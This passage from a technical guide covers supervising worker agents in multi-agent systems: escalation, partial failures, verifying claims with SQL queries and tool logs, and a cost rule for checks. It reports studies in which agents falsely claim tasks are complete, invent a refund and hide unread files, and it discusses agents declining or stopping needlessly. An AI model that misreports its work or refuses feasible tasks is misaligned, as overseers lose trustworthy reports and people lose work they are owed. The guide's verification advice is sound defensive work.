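The supervisor should turn to a person sooner if solving the problem requires authority it doesn't have, or if a mistake would be permanent. Tomašev and colleagues base this decision on reversibility. The supervisor can automatically reassign a failed subtask if it can undo the effects, but it should stop the work or go to a person when a critical, irreversible subtask fails. They also warn of alarm fatigue, in which people who receive too many requests start approving them without reading them.

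A good request to a person is short and offers a choice: "Worker A has prepared the 40 corrections but can't enter them, and worker B is unavailable until Monday. Nothing in the database has changed. Should I wait for B, or give A write access to these 40 entries until 6 p.m.?"

### Losing a capability midway

Suppose B accepts the corrections, saves 25 of them and then loses write access. B's earlier read-back was accurate, but B can no longer finish.

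In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) tested a similar situation in scripted scheduling and customer-service tasks. Each model had finished one step and still had another to do. When the researchers removed the tool for the second step and added a note that another system would handle that step, false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models.

The researchers made both changes together, so this result doesn't show that losing a tool alone makes models lie two thirds of the time. Some models may also have used "completed" to mean that they had nothing left to do themselves. In a follow-up test that separated the changes, removing the tool made models report their status more often, and the extra reports included both correct ones and false claims of completion.

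The supervisor can reduce this ambiguity by asking B how many entries it has saved and how many of the 40 are still wrong, instead of asking for a single status. A reply of "25 saved, 15 still wrong" is hard to mistake for a finished job, even if B expects another worker to do the rest.

B should return its partial results. In A2A, a worker can attach them to the task as artifacts, the protocol's containers for output. It can then pause the task if the access might come back, or end it as `FAILED`. It can also use `REJECTED`, since Google Cloud's definition covers an agent that discovers partway through that it can't proceed. Tomašev and colleagues recommend regular checkpoints in a standard format, so that a new worker can continue from the last checkpoint.

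Before assigning the other 15, the supervisor should read all 40 entries from the database. The connection may have dropped after B sent the 26th correction but before B received confirmation that the database had saved it. Repeating "set the amount to $410" would do no harm, but repeating "add $50" would add the money twice if the first correction had been saved. Briefs should state the final amount instead of the change wherever possible.

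Some actions can't be repeated safely. An email to a supplier can't be unsent, and a duplicate payment may take weeks to recover. The supervisor should put such steps last and hold them until code has confirmed the earlier ones. *GenCoord* similarly requires the second agent to do its share of the work only after the software has verified that the agent received the materials. In the invoice example, the worker that emails new balances would start only after code had confirmed that all 40 entries were correct.

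### Checking that the work is done

An A2A task marked `COMPLETED` is still only the worker's claim. As Tomašev and colleagues point out, the protocol doesn't require any further verification.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often such claims are false in 9,876 customer-service runs by eight models. The agent claimed success in 45% of the failed airline runs and 47% of the failed retail runs. In one example, an agent announced a $686 refund that did not exist in the database. The rate was 3% in telecoms, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. This check may have discouraged false claims, but telecoms tasks also differ from the others in many other ways that could explain the lower rate.

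In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents assigned long reviews left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. In 59% to 96% of their reports on incomplete runs, depending on the model, agents misleadingly claimed a full review or didn't mention that it was incomplete.

Asking the worker "Are you sure?" is a poor test. When Wang and colleagues questioned six models again after they had wrongly reported completion, all 820 answers were still wrong. But a direct question helped when a model had simply left out its status.

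Having another language model read the log isn't much better. Advani tried five judge models with five prompts, and none exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones, even with the full task specification. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages as evidence of success. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on held-out tasks. The judges, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the strongest models, so current ones may do better.

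For the invoices, the supervisor can avoid the question of trust by checking the database. If the approved corrections are in a table of their own, one query finds any that B didn't save:

```sql
SELECT c.invoice_id
FROM corrections AS c
LEFT JOIN invoices AS i ON i.invoice_id = c.invoice_id
WHERE i.amount IS NULL OR i.amount <> c.new_amount;
```

An empty result means every amount in the list is now in the invoice table. The supervisor's software should also confirm that the list has 40 rows, because an empty list would give the same result. Comparing the rest of the invoice table with a copy from before the run shows whether B changed anything else. The software should run these queries itself, with a read-only account, rather than ask B for the results.

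Tool-call records show which worker made each change and whether the call succeeded. In a review, they can also show which files the agent never opened. They are the best evidence when the result is hard to inspect directly. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that announced a confirmed flight booking without taking the page snapshot that would have shown the confirmation. It then added both flights to a real calendar. Anyone who checked only the calendar would have found support for the claim, but the tool-call record had no confirmation of the booking.

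Neither the query nor the log shows that the new amounts are right, so a person still has to compare five of them with the bills.

The supervisor should run the same checks when a worker reports that it hasn't finished. In a telecoms test by Wang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra identified its stage correctly every time during the task, but only 48% of the time after completing it. Its wrong answers all named an earlier stage. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same tendency. A supervisor that acted on such a report would assign finished work again, which is wasteful for a database update and much worse for a payment.

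### Whether workers will decline too much

One objection to letting a worker decline tasks is that it will refuse difficult tasks it could do. There is little direct evidence on this, because tests that use infeasible tasks often don't report how many feasible ones the same models refused.

Advani's data gives a rough upper limit on needless stops in one setting. In 753 of the 9,876 runs (7.6%), the agent failed and ended by saying it couldn't finish, handing the customer to a person, or asking whether to proceed. Another 361 failures had unclear endings. If all of these were needless stops, they would make up about 11% of runs. Many were probably honest reports after a real attempt, so the true figure should be lower, but explicitly inviting the worker to decline in the brief could raise it.

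Agents ask for help very often when it is available. In *How²* (2025), Llama 3.3 70B could consult a teacher while working out how to craft items in a Minecraft-like game, and it did so on 91% to 93% of tasks. Asking this often was reasonable, because the model completed only about 20% of the tasks alone and up to 59% with help. A capable worker that asked as often would burden whoever it asked unnecessarily. When the model took three or more actions before first asking, it did worse with most kinds of help than with none, perhaps partly because it asked late on harder tasks.

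Too many questions can also lower accuracy. When Lin and colleagues trained their questioning model without a penalty for repeated questions, accuracy on one set of programming problems fell from 83.6% to 81.3%, and the system became slower.

A supervisor can discourage needless refusals by requiring the worker to name a specific obstacle. If B claims that it can't update invoices, code can check this claim against the database's access rules and send the task back with the result. "This is too difficult" is harder to check, and a reliable worker that gives this reason will often be wrong. For a reversible subtask, the supervisor could ask B to try updating one invoice on a copy of the database before accepting the refusal.

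The developer should also measure refusals in trials that mix possible and impossible subtasks. For example, B could receive 20 invoices it can correct and 20 from a table it can't change. If it declines all 40, being allowed to decline has made it useless for this job, even though it never made a false claim.

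## Deciding when a check is worth its cost

A supervisor could compare tools, read a profile, ask a question and request a read-back before every subtask. These checks are reasonable for 40 changes to a company's accounts, but for finding a file they could easily take more work than the search.

### The case for assuming

In a fixed system, the developer has already chosen each worker's tools, so a supervisor that looks them up before every assignment usually learns nothing new. For known relationships that don't change, the A2A Project describes a simpler method: the developer writes the worker's details directly into the supervisor's settings, but someone has to update them whenever the worker changes.

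Checks also use tokens and time in systems that are already expensive. In MS-Eval, Ding and colleagues found that delegating generally costs more than having one agent do everything. Tomašev and colleagues would skip formal delegation for short, predictable, low-stakes tasks.

When failure would have only minor consequences, the supervisor can also learn more by letting a worker try a task than by asking whether it can do it. If worker A tries to save an invoice and the database returns "permission denied", the supervisor knows that A lacks the permission it needs. A's answer to a question would only be a prediction, which may be wrong.

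### A rule for deciding

Suppose the supervisor will assign the subtask unless a check raises an alarm. Whether the check is worthwhile depends on six quantities:

- p: the chance that the worker cannot do the subtask
- d: the share of such cases that the check catches
- L: the loss avoided by catching one
- c: the cost of the check
- f: the false alarm rate, the share of subtasks the worker can do that the check wrongly flags
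- A: the cost of a false alarm

The supervisor pays c every time. It saves L when the worker can't do the subtask and the check catches this, which has probability p·d. It loses A when the worker could have done the subtask but the check raises an alarm, which has probability (1 − p)·f. In all other cases, the check changes nothing. The supervisor should therefore check if

p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·A.

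Solving for p gives the break-even point, above which the check pays:

p = (c + f·A) / (d·L + f·A).

For example, suppose asking the worker a question costs 0.5 cents, a failed assignment wastes 20 cents, and a false alarm costs 4 cents because the supervisor has to find another worker. With d = 0.765 and f = 0.05, the break-even p is 0.7/15.5, or about 4.5%.

| Chance that the worker can't do it | Expected saving | Expected cost | Decision |
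|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.53 cents | 0.68 cents | Ask |
| 2% | 0.31 cents | 0.70 cents | Don't ask |

Only d comes from an experiment, and the other values are invented. It is the share of infeasible tasks that GPT-5.5 recognised in the test by Cheng and colleagues, or 1 minus its false continue rate of 23.5%. That rate ranged from 13.0% to 35.5% across the four benchmarks, but this would move the break-even point only between 4.0% and 5.3%. The false alarm rate, f, matters more here, since raising it to 20% would move the break-even point to 8.1%. The value of d applies only to missing tools, so a developer should measure it separately for missing permissions and low competence.

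The developer can estimate p, the probability that a worker lacks something it needs for a subtask, from past assignments. If a worker had what it needed 65 times in a row, p is below about 4.5% with 95% confidence, provided the new subtasks resemble the old ones.

This rule is a simple case of value-of-information theory, which *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. In this theory, information is worth paying for only if it could change a decision. If the supervisor will send the corrections to B whatever B answers, L is zero and asking wastes money.

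*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu et al., 2026) tested a related rule on agents deciding whether to question a user, in tasks such as flight booking and medical diagnosis. The rule did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives. Asking a person is a greater burden than asking a worker, but in both cases the agent has to weigh the value of the answer against the burden of asking.

Code can do this arithmetic, but a model can also follow such a rule if it has the probabilities. In one test in *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026), a model had to find a prize hidden in one of several boxes, and each look inside a box reduced the prize. If each look reduces the prize by 10%, the best policy is to guess once a box is more than 90% likely to hold it, and otherwise to look in the most likely box. Even Qwen3-8B, a small model, could follow the best policy when it had the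 probabilities. On more realistic tasks, such as deciding whether to test code before running it, agents without explicit probabilities chose poorly even after training. So it is probably better to give a supervisor the worker's failure rate than to tell it to "check when unsure".

### Three checks for a file search and a payment

Suppose the supervisor needs a worker to find a contract in a shared folder. The search changes nothing, so a failed attempt wastes only about 2 cents, and a false alarm costs 1 cent.

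The supervisor also needs a worker to pay a supplier $1,000. A worker with no tool for looking up the supplier's current bank details might take old ones from an email, and the company might never recover the money. The loss is therefore $1,000, and a false alarm costs $5 because a person has to review the payment.

The table applies the rule to three possible checks. All its inputs are invented except the question's d.

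| Check | c | d | f | Break-even p for the search | Break-even p for the payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code compares tool lists | 0.01 cents | 0.95 | 0.01 | 1.0% | 0.005% |
| Supervisor looks up a profile | 0.1 cents | 0.50 | 0.05 | 14% | 0.050% |
| Supervisor asks the worker | 0.5 cents | 0.765 | 0.05 | 35% | 0.033% |

If p is 2%, the comparison by code is the only check worth its cost for the file search, and only if a list of required tools already exists. If a model has to draft the list, which costs another 0.5 cents, the break-even value of p rises to about 27%, and the supervisor should assign the search without checking.

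For the payment task, each check would be worthwhile on its own, but the supervisor doesn't necessarily need all three. Once the worker passes the comparison by code, the chance that it lacks a tool falls from 2% to about 0.10%, which is still high enough to justify asking the worker. If the worker says yes, the chance falls to about 0.025%, and the profile lookup is no longer worthwhile. This calculation assumes that errors in the checks are independent. If the worker overlooks a tool that is also missing from the requirement list, the remaining risk is higher.

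A worker's rating of its own ability would be a poor substitute for these checks. *EAIR* (2026) studied business systems in which agents bid for work with such ratings. In 149 of 240 runs, the router failed to choose the only worker that could read the relevant policy. That worker caught the decisive clause in 84.1% of its reviews, while the generalist that received most of the work caught it in 35.4%. Comparing the workers' access rights would probably have identified the right one with little effort.

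### Matching the check to the stakes

A supervisor may need to check a fact before one action but not before another. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 60-day-old shipping address. An agent can reasonably use the address for some printed documents but should confirm it before shipping something valuable.

An agent should also decline without checking when the check is imperfect and the stakes are high enough. In the payment example, a 0.025% risk remains after the comparison and the question. For a $50,000 payment, that is an expected loss of about $13, which is more than the $5 a review costs. The supervisor should skip the question and send the payment to a person, because neither answer would change that decision.

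The experiments tested an adaptive policy, in which the agent chose its checks according to the action's consequences. On ToolSandbox, a set of simulated tasks such as sending messages, this policy reduced the cost of checking by 33.9% compared with a fixed policy that had the same information. Neither policy approved a harmful action in the cases used to score the checks, but both were very cautious. The adaptive policy led to an approved action in only 44% of those cases, and the fixed policy in 39%.

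The results were less favourable on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps. The adaptive policy reduced the cost of checking by 21.3% but completed 28.0% of tasks, compared with 30.5% for the fixed policy and 35.5% with no checks. A developer should therefore count completed tasks as well as prevented harm.

### Storing an answer

A supervisor can spread the cost of a check over many assignments by storing the answer. If one 0.5-cent question covers 100 file searches, the cost per search falls to 0.005 cents and the break-even point falls from 35% to 3.5%. But if the answer is a false alarm, the supervisor would withhold all 100 searches from a worker that could do them.

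How long the answer to a check remains useful depends on the next action. *Low-Altitude Agentic Networks* (2026) describes a system for groups of drones that stores each drone's skills with changing details, such as its position and energy, and records how long those details are valid. The paper argues that the information only has to be fresh enough for the next decision.

If a worker loses a necessary tool once every 100 days on average, a comparison that was correct yesterday has about a 1% chance of being wrong today. Based on the break-even points for the comparison by code, the supervisor could reuse the result for about a day for file searches, but for only about eight minutes for the payment. Because this comparison takes little compute, the supervisor should repeat it before every payment.

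Some events should cancel a stored answer immediately, however recent it is:

| Event | What to discard | What the supervisor can keep |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Success rates and the worker's answers about itself | Tool and permission comparisons, if the settings are the same |
| Changed tools | Tool comparisons and any answer that relied on them | Success rates on subtasks that don't use the changed tools |
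| Changed permissions | Permission comparisons and any answer that relied on them | Success rates, for use if the worker still has access |
| Recent failure | All answers for that kind of subtask, until someone finds the cause | Answers for unrelated subtasks |

Wang and colleagues measure a capability fingerprint once per model and then reuse it. This fingerprint is a good candidate for storage, but only if it is stored under the exact model version.

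The Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) sets similar rules for tool lists. A client can request the list again before its lifetime ends if a call fails unexpectedly, for example because the server can't find the tool. If a server marks a list as private, a client must not reuse it with a different access token, so a supervisor couldn't use one worker's list to judge another worker that has a different token.

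The same rules let a client use an expired list when it can't reach the server. That is fine for a file search, but a supervisor should delay a payment until it has a current list.

Some permissions expire too soon for a stored record of them to be useful. Tomašev and colleagues suggest standing permissions for routine, reversible work, but would grant access to sensitive systems only when a task needs it and only for that task. The supervisor therefore has to check access to sensitive systems for each task that needs it.

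### Trying instead of asking

For the file search, the best test is probably to have the worker try it. A successful attempt finishes the job at no extra cost, while a failed one wastes the money spent on it. Asking first is worthwhile only if the rule holds with L set to the cost of a failed attempt. That cost was 2 cents for the search, which gave a break-even point of 35%. Since p was 2%, the supervisor should let the worker try.

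This works only if the supervisor can recognise a failure. Otherwise, L must also include the harm from using a wrong result. The supervisor's software should judge the attempt by opening the file and checking the contract's name and date. Asking the worker whether it succeeded is much less reliable. Kaddour and colleagues found that agents remained overconfident after finishing a task.

Retrying quickly becomes less worthwhile as failures accumulate. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), which compares searching further with asking a person, assumes that each failed search tends to make the next one less likely to succeed. Suppose p, the chance that the worker can't do the search, starts at 2%, and a worker that can do it still fails 20% of the time by accident. Then p rises to about 9% after one failure, 34% after two, and 72% after three. The supervisor should therefore ask after the third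 failure, or sooner if an error message names a missing tool. It can give the worker other work while it waits for an answer, which reduces the time lost by asking.

A trial can also cover a small part of a larger subtask. Before assigning all 40 corrections, the supervisor could have the worker correct one invoice and then read that entry from the database. Many databases let software make a change and cancel it before it becomes permanent, which tests write access without altering the accounts. But one success is very weak evidence that the worker will get the other 39 amounts right.

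Side effects can rule out a trial. Tomašev and colleagues list financial trades, database deletions and external emails as examples of irreversible actions. Even a temporary database change is unsafe if it triggers an email to the supplier. Giving real invoices to another company's worker is also irreversible, because the supervisor can't take the information back, so a trial of such a worker should use invented invoices.

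Paying the supplier one cent first could test the bank details, but it is still a real payment and wouldn't show that the worker can authorise $1,000. A practice version of the payment system is safer if it has the same tools and limits as the real one.

### Choosing the least check

These are starting points, and a developer should adjust them using measured costs and failure rates.

| Situation | Least check |
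|---|---|
| Familiar worker, unchanged settings, cheap and reversible subtask | None beforehand; let it try and check the result |
| Tools or permissions changed since the last assignment | A new comparison by code |
| Long but reversible subtask | A comparison by code, then a trial on a small part |
| Several workers have the right tools and permissions | A lookup of their measured success rates |
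| New kind of subtask with unclear requirements | A question about which tool and permission each step needs |
| Another company's worker | Its agent card, then a trial with invented data |
| Irreversible action with a limited possible loss | A fresh comparison by code and a read-back |
| Irreversible action with a very large possible loss | A fresh comparison by code and a person's approval |

A reviewer can judge an existing system as follows:

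- Choose five recent assignments and find out what the supervisor knew about each worker's tools and permissions, and how old that information was.
- In a test copy, remove a tool that a worker needs. See whether the supervisor stops assigning the affected subtasks, and how long it takes.
- List every irreversible action and confirm that software checks the worker's access immediately before each one.
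- Look for a model version and a date on every stored success rate.
- Compare the number of false alarms with the number of failures that the checks caught. If nobody records false alarms, the team can't know whether its checks are worth their cost.
- Find any check whose result has never changed an assignment, and ask what result would.
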